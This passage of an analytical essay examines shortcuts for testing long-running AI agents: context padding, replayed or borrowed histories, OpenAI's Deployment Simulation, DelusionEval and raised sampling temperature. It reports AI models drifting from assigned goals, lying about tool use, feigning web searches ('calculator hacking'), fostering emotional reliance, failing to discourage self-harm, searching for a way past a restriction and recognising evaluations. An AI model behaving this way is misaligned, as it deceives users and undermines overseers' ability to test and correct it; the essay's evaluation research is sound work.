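| 64,000 | 70% | 32% | 0.4% |
| 128,000 | 90% | 22% | 4% |
| 256,000 | beyond its limit | 58% | 35% |
| 512,000 | beyond its limit | 79% | 25% |

Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with the false premise, was at most 8.3% in every condition. No model invented an answer in any of the 5,760 responses to questions about missing facts. But declining counts as correct on those questions, so a model that declined everything would also get a perfect score. Sonnet 5 sometimes declined questions it could have answered. At the longest length, in about three quarters of its failures to recall a fact from the markdown version, it said it had insufficient information.

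Eliav also repeated one fixed set of 20 questions at every length, and refusals still rose, so harder questions in the longer versions are unlikely to explain the increase. But the added text consisted of thousands of similar entries with overlapping attributes, which gave the models more chances to confuse one entry with another. Formatting also affected recall. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku recalled 38% of facts from plain text and 82% to 87% when the same facts were in markdown, prose or tables.

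These results don't show that long use leaves sycophancy unchanged. Agreeing with a wrong number about a fictional star is very different from gradually giving in to someone after weeks of conversation. The encyclopedia text used as padding has no user arguing, complaining or confiding in the model. If sycophancy builds up through exchanges with a user, no amount of padding will reveal it, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the model is safe for long conversations.

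### Is the problem steps or tokens?

An experiment has to vary steps and tokens separately to show whether padding the context has the same effect as doing more work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tried to do this with nine models and 10,664 runs. Three of its four task types gave the agent a stream of operations: updating account balances, tracking a variable through a series of assignments, or editing a string. In the fourth, the agent followed a hidden chain of links by calling a tool.

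For the first three kinds of task, Mittal compared three conditions with the same number of operations. In the natural condition, the agent received one operation per turn and kept the full history. In the compressed condition, it had the same number of turns but kept only a recent part of the history and a record of the current state. In the "padded" condition, it received all the operations in one turn.

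Mittal found that each time the number of operations doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 in the natural condition, 0.69 in the compressed condition and 0.40 in the padded condition. A fall of 0.44 multiplies the odds by about 0.64. If an agent succeeded 90% of the time on 2 operations, its success rate on 32 operations, which is four doublings, would be about 61% in the natural condition, 36% in the compressed condition and 65% in the padded condition.

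The experiment doesn't establish Mittal's conclusion that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, drives the decline. Despite its name, the padded condition contains no filler, so it doesn't test the effect of extra text. It puts all the operations into one turn, and success starts lower but declines at about the same rate. The compressed condition shortens the context, but it may also remove information that the agent needs, which would explain the steeper decline equally well. No condition adds irrelevant tokens while keeping the agent's work and history the same.

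Mittal also found that per-step accuracy on the longer tasks fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last, and took this as a sign that the hazard rises. But accuracy could also fall this way with a constant hazard if errors persist. If an agent had a 2% chance of making its first error at each of 30 steps and never recovered from it, its accuracy would average about 90% over the first ten steps and 60% over the last ten. Measuring the hazard requires excluding the steps after the first error.

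Some of the paper's other figures are unreliable. It projects a success rate of 0.42 over 8 steps from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 0.02. The models it tests are also old or small, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) offers better evidence that dependent work causes problems that its length alone doesn't explain. Nine models repaired web applications in tasks with up to eight levels of dependent repairs. The mean score fell from 83.4% on the shallowest tasks to 23.1% on the deepest, while the median prompt grew from 47,500 tokens to 107,500. Most of that growth came by the fourth level, but scores kept falling after it. Scores also fell with depth among runs with similar prompt sizes. Deeper tasks may be harder for other reasons, so this doesn't isolate accumulated errors, but it does mean that a short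 task padded to 107,500 tokens is a poor substitute for a deep one.

### Padding compared with real work of the same length

A direct test replaces an agent's history with filler of the same length. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used this test in a study of goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with the goal of minimising carbon emissions, but were instructed to pursue profit first, temporarily, and then return to the original goal. In the main experiments, the longer an agent had pursued profit, the worse it generally was at switching back.

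The researchers then replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. They kept the messages that pressed the agent to favour profit after the switch. Drift was much lower for all four models on nearly every measure, and it rose only slightly as the filler grew. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell shares it should have sold. So for most of this drift, the content of the history mattered far more than its length.

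The models are old, and a message of one repeated token is unusually artificial padding. The more recent *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) finds that newer agents often drift when they continue the history of a weaker agent that drifted, but it doesn't test padding.

Added text can also cause a failure that doesn't occur in ordinary work of the same length. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the model received a record, increased a counter by one, copied a code, added two numbers and checked whether the code had appeared before. Serval ran the task with 20 random seeds and kept the model's own answers in its history.

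Without added text, the model never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps. Late in the run, it mainly had trouble recognising repeated codes, and the hazard for these errors rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. The late errors included missed repeats of codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier and new codes wrongly reported as repeats. The model was no worse late in the run than early on at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier.

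Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each new record. The counter, which had not failed before, now failed in all 20 runs, and the result was the same on a second machine. Repeated codes had already occurred without the added text. Their error rate was now 1.2 times the original, but the 95% interval, from 0.71 to 2.1, was too wide to show whether the text sped up this failure.

Prompt length is an unlikely explanation. Each block was removed from the history after its step, so at step 100 the median prompt was only about 14% longer than without the blocks. Serval suggests that the block may disrupt the layout the model uses to continue counting from its previous answer. In a related test, he raised one counter value in the history by 10, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs.

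The counter failure looks like an artifact, but the block may instead have accelerated a very rare organic failure at least 19-fold, since zero errors in 8,000 steps is still consistent with a hazard of up to about 0.0004 per step. Some deployed systems also insert retrieved documents or stored memories before each message. In those systems the counter failure could be organic, and a test without such text would miss it. The experiment covers only one small model, with its reasoning mode off, on one synthetic task.

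### Letting the work fill the context

A tester can make the agent's environment larger instead of adding filler. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) use 15 office-style tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and course pages into a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the number of courses, emails or products grows. The researchers measure the environment's size by the tokens needed to describe everything the agent would have to read, and vary it from 8,000 to 256,000. The agent has to find and read this material through tool calls, which fill its context as it works.

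| Model | 8,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 74.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

These failures resemble organic ones more closely than any failures that padding produced. One agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop that had more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration level correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. For most models, the number of tool calls stopped growing once the environment passed 96,000 tokens, even though there was more to read. Padding can't reveal incomplete searches like these, because nobody expects the agent to search the filler.

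The disadvantage is that a larger environment also requires more work. Finding every exam among 50 courses takes more correct steps than finding them among five, so accuracy would fall even if the model worked equally well throughout. *LOCA-bench* increases the number of tokens and steps together, so it can't separate their effects. At the largest size, the material exceeds the context windows of some models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and the software discards the oldest text, which adds another cause of failure.

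Zeng and colleagues partly address this by testing ways to reduce the text in the context at 128,000 tokens. When GPT-5.2 could write code to call its tools and return only the final results, its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 49.3%. Summarising the history gave 36.0%. Each score comes from 75 runs, so the drop from 38.7% to 36.0% is a difference of two runs. None of the methods brought accuracy back to the 72% the model achieved in the smallest environment, which suggests that a crowded context accounts for only part of the decline.

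Work can fill the context even without tools. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) had models read a long list of records, apply the same simple operation to each and write out every result. Average accuracy across seven open-weight models fell by 62.8% as combined input and output grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models often performed the operation correctly but on the wrong record. In one task, they wrote correctly sorted lists whose contents didn't match the list they were supposed to sort. Removing the record numbers made this problem much worse at 128,000 tokens, lowering accuracy on the sorting task by 64.3%.

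A model can lose its place in a list only while working through one, so a single question after 128,000 tokens of filler wouldn't expose this failure. The test is still far from ordinary agent work, because each model writes its answer in one go, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and receives no feedback that might reveal a skipped record.

### Applying the five checks

The failures are already evidence against padding as a general substitute for long use. Serval's model failed at the counter when text was added, but it failed to recognise repeats without any added text. The cause of the extra refusals in *When Refusals Fail* is unclear.

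*LOCA-bench* shows why a short test isn't enough to rank models. Of its seven models, GPT-5.2 rose from fifth in the smallest environment to first in the largest, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from last to second. Padding would be useful if it predicted such changes with less compute than long runs need. We don't know whether it does, because none of these padding experiments compares its ranking with one from long unstressed runs.

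The dose-response check needs a change for padding. Extrapolating to zero added temperature or user pressure estimates the failure rate in ordinary use, but extrapolating to zero padding gives the failure rate of a short test, because an agent with no padding is at the start of its run. The useful comparison is between a run padded to 100,000 tokens and one whose own work has reached 100,000 tokens. The shape of the curve still matters, because Grok 4 Fast's collapse between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and GPT-4.1-nano's refusals, which rose and then fell, both suggest more than one kind of failure.

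The stock-trading study comes closest to that comparison, which is also the matched control. In that study, filler produced much less drift than real history of the same length. No comparable experiment shows that filler reproduces a current agent's failures at the same context length.

Checking a forecast takes fewer steps for padding than for most other shortcuts, because padding is only meant to reproduce a later point in one context window. For the agent that fills its window in 100 steps, a team could pad the context to 150,000 tokens, write down the predicted rate of instruction violations, and then run the agent normally for 75 steps. Two hundred such runs would take 15,000 steps, compared with up to 560,000 in the earlier example. Padding also saves the least time when the normal runs are this short, which is when it is easiest to trust.

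| Failure | Does padding reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| Neglect of an instruction that is still in the context | Plausibly, if the filler resembles real tool output and sits where that output would sit |
| Poor reasoning over distant information | Yes in some models, though the size of the effect varies greatly |
| Errors in dependent steps | No, because the filler contains no earlier decisions |
| Locking onto earlier outputs | No, because the model didn't write the filler |
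| Losses in summaries | It can trigger a compaction, but doesn't test whether instructions survive among real work |
| Repeated attempts at an obstacle | No, because the agent makes no additional attempts |
| Adaptation between user and model | No, because there is no exchange to adapt to |

Even in the top two rows, the evidence supports using padding to find weaknesses, not to estimate how often they will occur in ordinary use.

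Padding may be more useful as a control than as a way to provoke failures. It could help explain, for example, why OpenAI's models remembered instructions less well during long runs. If an agent breaks a rule after 80 steps of real work, a tester can replace the work with the same number of tokens of realistic filler and leave the rule in place. If the agent still breaks the rule, length or dilution is a likely cause. Otherwise, the tester should look for the cause in the history that the filler replaced.

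## Can a recorded or borrowed history stand in for a real one?

A transcript can supply the earlier decisions that cause many late failures, which filler can't. A tester who wants to see what an agent does at step 81 can put 80 recorded steps into the context and have the agent take only the next one. The model processes the recorded steps in seconds, whereas carrying them out might take hours of waiting for programs to run and people to answer.

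Starting a test from a history in which the model is already off its goal saves time because the tester doesn't measure how often the model would reach that point. Suppose 1% of ordinary runs have slipped off their goal by step 80, and 70% of those stay off it. About 0.7% of all runs then end badly, but a test that starts every run from an off-goal history will give a figure of 70%, which is how often the model fails to recover. To turn that into a failure rate for ordinary runs, the tester also needs the 1%, which takes long runs to measure.

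The reliability of the result depends on where the history comes from.

| Source of the history | What is authentic | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model's own run | Its decisions and wording | Anything the tester edited, and any outside files or services that have changed since |
| Another model's run | Decisions made on the same task | The tested model might never have made them |
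| Real people talking to an older model | What people asked and how they reacted | They were reacting to the older model's replies |

### Restarting the model's own run

The most faithful version restarts a model partway through one of its own runs. Suppose a team saves an agent's context and files at step 800 and restarts it from there 50 times, for 20 steps each. Including the original run, that takes 1,800 steps, while 50 fresh runs to step 820 would take 41,000.

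Restarts also preserve history that short runs lose. If OpenAI's persistent model learned from each blocked attempt to get past a restriction, a restart at the fortieth attempt would preserve what it had learned from the first 39. To study instructions that disappear in summaries, a team can repeatedly restart an agent just before a compaction and count how often the instruction survives.

But restarts from the same history aren't independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.3, then 200 restarts spread over 10 histories give about as much information as 30 separate runs. The team also has to do the slow runs first to record the histories. When the developer releases a new version of the model, those recordings come from the old version, and the team must either repeat the slow runs or accept the mismatch.

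In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, tasks whose details a simulated user revealed over several turns. They then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept everything else the same, and had the model write its final answer again.

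Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points out of 100. The effect was much larger for some tasks and models. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required function calls and fell by 13.3 on coding tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's average score across all tasks fell by 14.9 points.

The placeholder also made the history shorter, so Li and colleagues ran a control in which they repeated the word until the text was as long as the original reply. In the 264 conversations that allowed a full comparison, scores rose by 6.9 points with the short placeholder and 6.8 with the long one. Shortening the history therefore doesn't explain the effect, which is consistent with the filler test in the stock-trading study.

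So a transcript with authentic user messages and substitute replies is a different test from the original conversation, and may be easier or harder depending on the task and the model. Keeping only the most recent original replies wouldn't reliably solve the problem. In 237 conversations where a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, the researchers replaced one earlier reply at a time. The final score improved for 31.5% of the positions they tested, worsened for 10.8% and stayed the same for the rest. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference.

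Some of those changes are probably noise. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs, even at temperature zero. They had also selected conversations that went badly, so some would probably have improved on any rerun.

The user messages stayed the same throughout, which limits what the experiment can show about real conversations. A person who asked for a program and received only "Acknowledged" would be very unlikely to continue with the same messages.

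### Taking over from a weaker agent

Borrowing another model's run avoids the slow part. *Inherited Goal Drift* shows how much this can change a result. Its main experiments use the simulated investment fund from the earlier goal-drift study. The agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) tells it to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions. When the newer models ran the fund themselves for 30 steps, they showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations.

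The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model that had drifted during its 30 steps, and continue for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

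GPT-5.1 was the only model that recovered consistently in every version of the test. In the hardest version, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit without being told when. GPT-4o mini ran those 32 steps and the next 10, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested new money to pursue it, but they didn't sell the low-emission shares that GPT-4o mini had bought.

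That is a milder failure than adopting the wrong goal, and unclear instructions can contribute to it. The researchers had added a line to the prompt saying that the whole budget, including existing investments, must serve the current goal. Without that line, GPT-5 mini also struggled in the simpler takeover test.

It is debatable whether these takeovers reveal a weakness or create one. The newer models hadn't drifted when they worked alone, so the test put them in a position they might never have reached. That evidence is limited, though, because each model had only 10 runs in this environment, and 10 runs without drift are compatible with a true drift rate as high as 31% per run.

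The borrowed history contained praise as well as bad trades, because stakeholders in this simulation praise an agent once it drifts. The new model therefore inherited approval for a policy it had never chosen. After one takeover, Qwen3-235B cited the fund's growing reputation and positive recognition while continuing to favour a renewable energy company. Every takeover in the pressure test also began from the same GPT-4o mini run, so the repetitions show how much the models' later behaviour varied, but not whether another drifting history would have had the same effect.

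A model's own history can also have this pull. In a separate test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched.

This test isn't quite natural either, even though each model wrote its own history. The researchers edited the original prompt instead of announcing a change, which made earlier obedience look like disobedience. In one transcript, the reasoning version of Sonnet concluded that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate", although it had been following the instructions it had at the time.

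Whether inherited drift counts as organic therefore depends on how a company uses the model. If a cheap model starts each task and a stronger one finishes it, or if the company upgrades the model partway through a long task, ordinary use produces borrowed histories and the drift is organic. If one agent does the whole task, a test with a borrowed history measures only how it recovers from a mistake it may rarely make.

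A matched control could help separate the causes. The tester would keep the same trades, messages and portfolio but tell the new model that another agent had made the earlier decisions. If the drift disappeared, the original result would have depended on the model treating those decisions as its own. If the drift continued, the portfolio or the messages would be more likely causes.

The results also varied with the environment. When the researchers repeated the takeover test in a simulated hospital queue, only Qwen3-235B showed notable remaining drift. They suggest this is because sorting patients is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the simulations also differed in length and in the values at stake.

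### Histories that are too good

A borrowed history can also be better than the one the tested model would have produced. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) tested function calling with 109 conversations in which human annotators played both the user and the assistant. Before each test turn, the model received the correct conversation so far, including the correct function calls.

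Llama 3.1 405B appeared to do better in longer conversations. Alkhouli and colleagues warn that this may be an artifact, because a longer history gives the model more correct examples to copy. They didn't test that explanation, and only 25 of their examples had 11 or more user turns. But if they are right, a correct history can hide the decline a long test is meant to find, or make it look like an improvement.

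The error rates from Rahman and colleagues' software-repair runs show how large the distortion could be. If the chance of an error depends only on the previous step, a test that always supplies a correct history would measure a 3.0% error rate at any length, and one that always starts after a mistake would measure 40.4%. The same model's error rate would level off near 5% when it worked from its own history.

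However, histories written by a weaker model don't always lower a score. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GPT-4 to write the assistant's earlier replies in conversations of up to eight user turns, then replaced them with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across six variants of a small model, Olmo 3 7B, no score changed by more than 2 points. The ranking of the variants stayed the same on one measure. On the other, only the top two swapped places, and they were 0.3 points apart after the change.

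The design of the conversations probably explains much of this stability. Each user message made a complete request on a related topic, so the model could answer it without relying on the earlier replies. In the investment fund, by contrast, each decision started from the portfolio that earlier decisions had created. A borrowed history is safer when the next task doesn't depend on it, but that independence makes the task a poor test of failures that build up.

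### Replaying real conversations before a release

Companies that run chat assistants can also use their users' past conversations as histories. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses them to forecast a model's behaviour before release. The method, called Deployment Simulation, picks a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic and keeps the conversation through that message (the prefix). It discards the rest and has the new model write the next reply.

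A grading model then checks the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content, invented facts and lying about tool use. The team uses the share of bad replies as its forecast. After release, it applies the same graders to real traffic and compares the two rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The team removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's use.

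Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of prohibited content over three model changes. In 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. The existing tests did so in 7 (54%).

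Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Those prompts produced no extremist replies from any model, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, Deployment Simulation still leads the difficult prompts, 9 out of 10 to 7 out of 10, but that advantage is much less certain. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, Deployment Simulation scored 20 and the difficult prompts scored 16.

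A tougher test compares Deployment Simulation with a simple forecast that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. Deployment Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its average score over all 20 was slightly worse. The statistical test did not support the claim that it was better (p = 0.66). Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation was closer in 8. But selecting those categories puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage, and nobody knows before a release which categories they will be.

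The table gives some of the individual forecasts, as bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
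| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, and assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been much more accurate.

Such large errors were unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times across the three model changes. It also describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the team recorded them before seeing the results. The team recorded forecasts before the release, then revised them afterwards, in April 2026, once it had improved the simulation. It still hadn't looked at the results it would use to check them. Neither version was significantly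 more accurate than assuming no change.

### Was the history wrong, or the test environment?

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team could find out how much of the error came from borrowing GPT-5.2's conversations. It had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in GPT-5.4's own conversations, which gave three rates to compare:

- the forecast, from GPT-5.4 continuing GPT-5.2's conversations
- the rate when GPT-5.4 continued its own conversations in the test environment
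- GPT-5.4's rate in real use

The forecast and the failure rate on the model's own conversations differ only in the history used, so any gap between them is prefix error. Any gap between that rate and the rate in real use is environment error, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. If borrowed histories halved a rate and the test environment doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

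The largest prefix error was about 2.5-fold, so the worst forecast would have been off by that much if the environment had been perfect. Borrowed histories therefore can't explain most of the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. Even if they accounted for a factor of 2.5, the environment must have contributed a further factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the test and the software that ran ChatGPT, which they have since corrected.

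This is the most useful measurement here of how much a borrowed history distorts results, and the distortion looks modest compared with what happened in the investment fund. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, so their replies were probably similar. Each test also covered only one reply, while the fund's new managers made decisions for 10 steps. And prefix error reflects changes between the two releases in both what users asked and how the assistant replied, and these changes might partly offset each other.

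Histories from much older models gave less accurate forecasts. The team repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, which is modestly better than chance. Researchers without access to a company's private data can use WildChat as a rough check.

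### Do replayed conversations look like tests?

Real conversations also contain fewer signs of a test. The team asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from ordinary use or an evaluation. The model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts in each group of standard tests.

The model's written reasoning showed a similar pattern. In 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, it included discussion of how the model was being overseen or graded. In the standard tests, the rate ranged from 0.84% to 76%. This gives replayed conversations a clear advantage over filler and simulated users.

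However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment, so the results don't show whether a model would detect replies in its history that it would never have written. A model taking over from a very different one might well treat the change as suspicious.

### What one regenerated reply can't show

Deployment Simulation can find a failure that wasn't in the original conversations. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. According to a later reconstruction, an automated search of GPT-5.1's replies to GPT-5 users would have found it before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour the team knew of in that period, so we can't tell how often such a search would succeed.

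OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It can also miss failures that occur late in a conversation, because each forecast is an average over replies from every stage. Suppose one reply in 1,000 comes after turn 200, and a certain failure is 50 times as common there as it is earlier. The late failures would raise the overall rate by only about 5%, so even an almost perfect forecast of that rate could fail to reveal them.

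A tester could deal with this by sampling more long conversations and reporting those results separately. Williams and colleagues propose a similar approach for rare failures, oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

Adding more long prefixes still wouldn't show what happens after the new model's first reply. If a new model is slightly more flattering, a user may confide more in it, and after 50 exchanges the conversation may look nothing like those in the old data. In early experiments, the team simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. But the team forecasts the share of single replies that break a rule, so that result has little bearing on failures that need many exchanges to develop.

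The forecast for emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on the assistant, was about a third of the real rate. Of the 20 categories, this one is closest to gradual adaptation between user and model. The size of the error alone doesn't show that adaptation caused it, since an unrealistic test environment affected other forecasts too.

### Continuing conversations that went badly wrong

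A random sample of ChatGPT traffic contains few conversations with people in serious trouble. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the chat records of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. It drew 589 passages of up to 20 messages from these records, most of them from conversations with GPT-4o. At each user message, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. The next test used the original transcript again, so the new reply never affected later messages.

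Another model graded the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, expressing romantic interest or discouraging self-harm. In earlier work, its labels matched human judgments 77.9% of the time. Newer models generally behaved better than the original chatbots, but varied widely. GPT-5.4 mini showed the four delusion-related behaviours at an average rate of 11.2%, compared with about 70% for Grok 4.20.

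To measure the effect of a longer history, Moore and colleagues kept these passages the same and included more of the conversation that preceded them. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Because the passages were the same, the rise can't be explained simply by users writing more alarming messages later on. But this test was only possible in conversations with at least 350 earlier messages, so the rise may not apply to others.

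The longer history also contained more bad behaviour by the original chatbot, so GPT-5.4 might have been copying what it saw, as the newer models sometimes did in the investment fund. The researchers checked this with a statistical model that included the number of extra messages and how often the same behaviour had already appeared in the assistant's earlier replies.

Some of the effect of length remained. For every 100 extra messages, delusion-related behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points and behaviour suggesting a personal relationship rose by about 6. Replies that discouraged harm fell by about 4 points. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping someone cause harm.

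This control makes it unlikely that direct copying of the same behaviour explains the whole effect, but it doesn't show that any 100 messages would produce it. The earlier conversation also contained the user's beliefs, the tone of the relationship and other kinds of chatbot behaviour, which could all influence the next reply. Replacing it with an equally long but ordinary conversation would be a better test of length alone.

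The study also checked the replay method by running GPT-4o on these passages. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, and sycophancy in 35.5%, compared with 62.2%. The check is partial because GPT-4o had written only about 64% of the original passages, but the gap is still large.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the passages. They looked for places where the original chatbot had behaved badly, so a fresh attempt would tend to look better even in a perfect replay. The replay also lacked the original system prompt and any memories the chatbot had stored from other conversations. Moore and colleagues therefore warn that their test may underestimate how often these behaviours occur in real use.

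It could also overestimate them, because GPT-4o's earlier replies may put a newer model in a situation it would never have reached by itself. Someone who had talked to GPT-5.4 from the start might have received more disagreement, stopped sooner or never developed the same beliefs. But if a company replaces the model behind a chat that someone has used for months, the new model does inherit the old one's replies. In that case, a replay comes close to what would happen on the person's next message, if it includes the same system prompt and stored memories.

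## Does a higher sampling temperature bring failures forward?

Replaying old conversations can only test a model at points that some earlier conversation reached. Raising the sampling temperature is meant to make the model reach bad points more often. It is the easiest stressor to apply, because the tester changes one number and needs no filler, transcript or simulated user. But it doesn't take the model any further into a long run, so it is useful only if it makes naturally occurring failures more frequent without changing what they are.

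### What heating does to a rare token

At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The odds of one token against another are the first probability divided by the second. Temperature T changes those odds by a simple rule:

odds at T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

At T = 1.5, the exponent is two thirds, which has the following effect on an unlikely token.

| Odds against the likeliest token at T = 1 | Odds at T = 1.5 | Increase |
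|---|---|---|
| One in ten | About one in five | 2.2 times |
| One in a thousand | One in a hundred | 10 times |
| One in a million | One in ten thousand | 100 times |

Raising the temperature speeds up different failures by different factors, and the rarest speed up the most. Suppose an agent could make either of two mistakes at the same point, each depending on one token. It might send a draft too early, at odds of one in 1,000, or delete a folder, at odds of one in a million. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 changes those odds to one in 100 and one in 10,000, so there are 100 early sends for every deletion instead of 1,000. A tester who assumed that deletions had also increased tenfold would estimate their normal odds at one in 100,000, ten times too high.

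If a failure depends on one token, the tester can reverse the temperature formula to recover the exact odds at the normal temperature. But if the interface shows token probabilities, the tester can read those odds directly, without raising the temperature or sampling anything.

The formula for the effect of heat in reliability testing has the same form as the one for sampling temperature. Under the chemical law behind Escobar and Meeker's electronics example, the speed of a reaction is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is an energy barrier, k is a constant and T is the absolute temperature. In a language model, the gap between two tokens' raw scores takes the place of the barrier. In both cases, the same rise in temperature causes a larger speed-up when the barrier is higher. This is one reason NIST tells engineers to separate the kinds of failure.

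Heating a circuit speeds up a physical process, such as corrosion, that also wears the circuit out in normal use. Raising the sampling temperature, however, only changes how tokens are drawn from the model's scores. Given the same text, the model computes the same scores at T = 1.5 as at T = 1.

Most systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which complicates the formula. A common method, top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. In the earlier example, with two tokens at 99% and 1%, top-p at 95% always removes the second token. At T = 2 that token rises to about 9%, so top-p keeps both, assuming that the software applies temperature first, as it usually does. If the second token is a mistake, the test now produces it about 9% of the time, although the deployed system could never make it. This failure is an artifact of the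 test, and no acceleration factor can convert its rate back to zero.

### Why long failures may become rarer

Many of the failures that matter in long runs require competent work after the first bad choice. A higher temperature makes that choice more likely, but it also makes errors more likely at every later token.

Suppose, as a toy model, that each token sampled at T = 1 has odds of 0.001 of being a slip that permanently derails the output. About 37% of 1,000-token outputs then contain no slip. At T = 1.5 the odds rise to 0.01, and only about 0.005% of outputs contain none.

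A harmful plan that begins with a one-in-a-thousand choice at T = 1 and then needs 1,000 more tokens without a slip succeeds in about one output in 2,700 at that temperature and one in 2.1 million at T = 1.5. At the higher temperature, the plan starts ten times as often but succeeds nearly 800 times less often. With these figures, raising the temperature to 1.5 makes the complete failure more common only if the plan needs fewer than about 256 tokens after the first choice. The OpenAI model that spent about an hour looking for a way past a restriction would have needed far more tokens than that.

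The toy model overstates the risk of failure in one respect, because real agents recover from many slips. It understates the risk in another, because it represents the slip as a single token. If the same odds of 0.001 were spread over 1,000 nonsense tokens, at one in a million each, then each would become 100 times as likely at T = 1.5. Their combined odds would be 0.1, making a long coherent output practically impossible.

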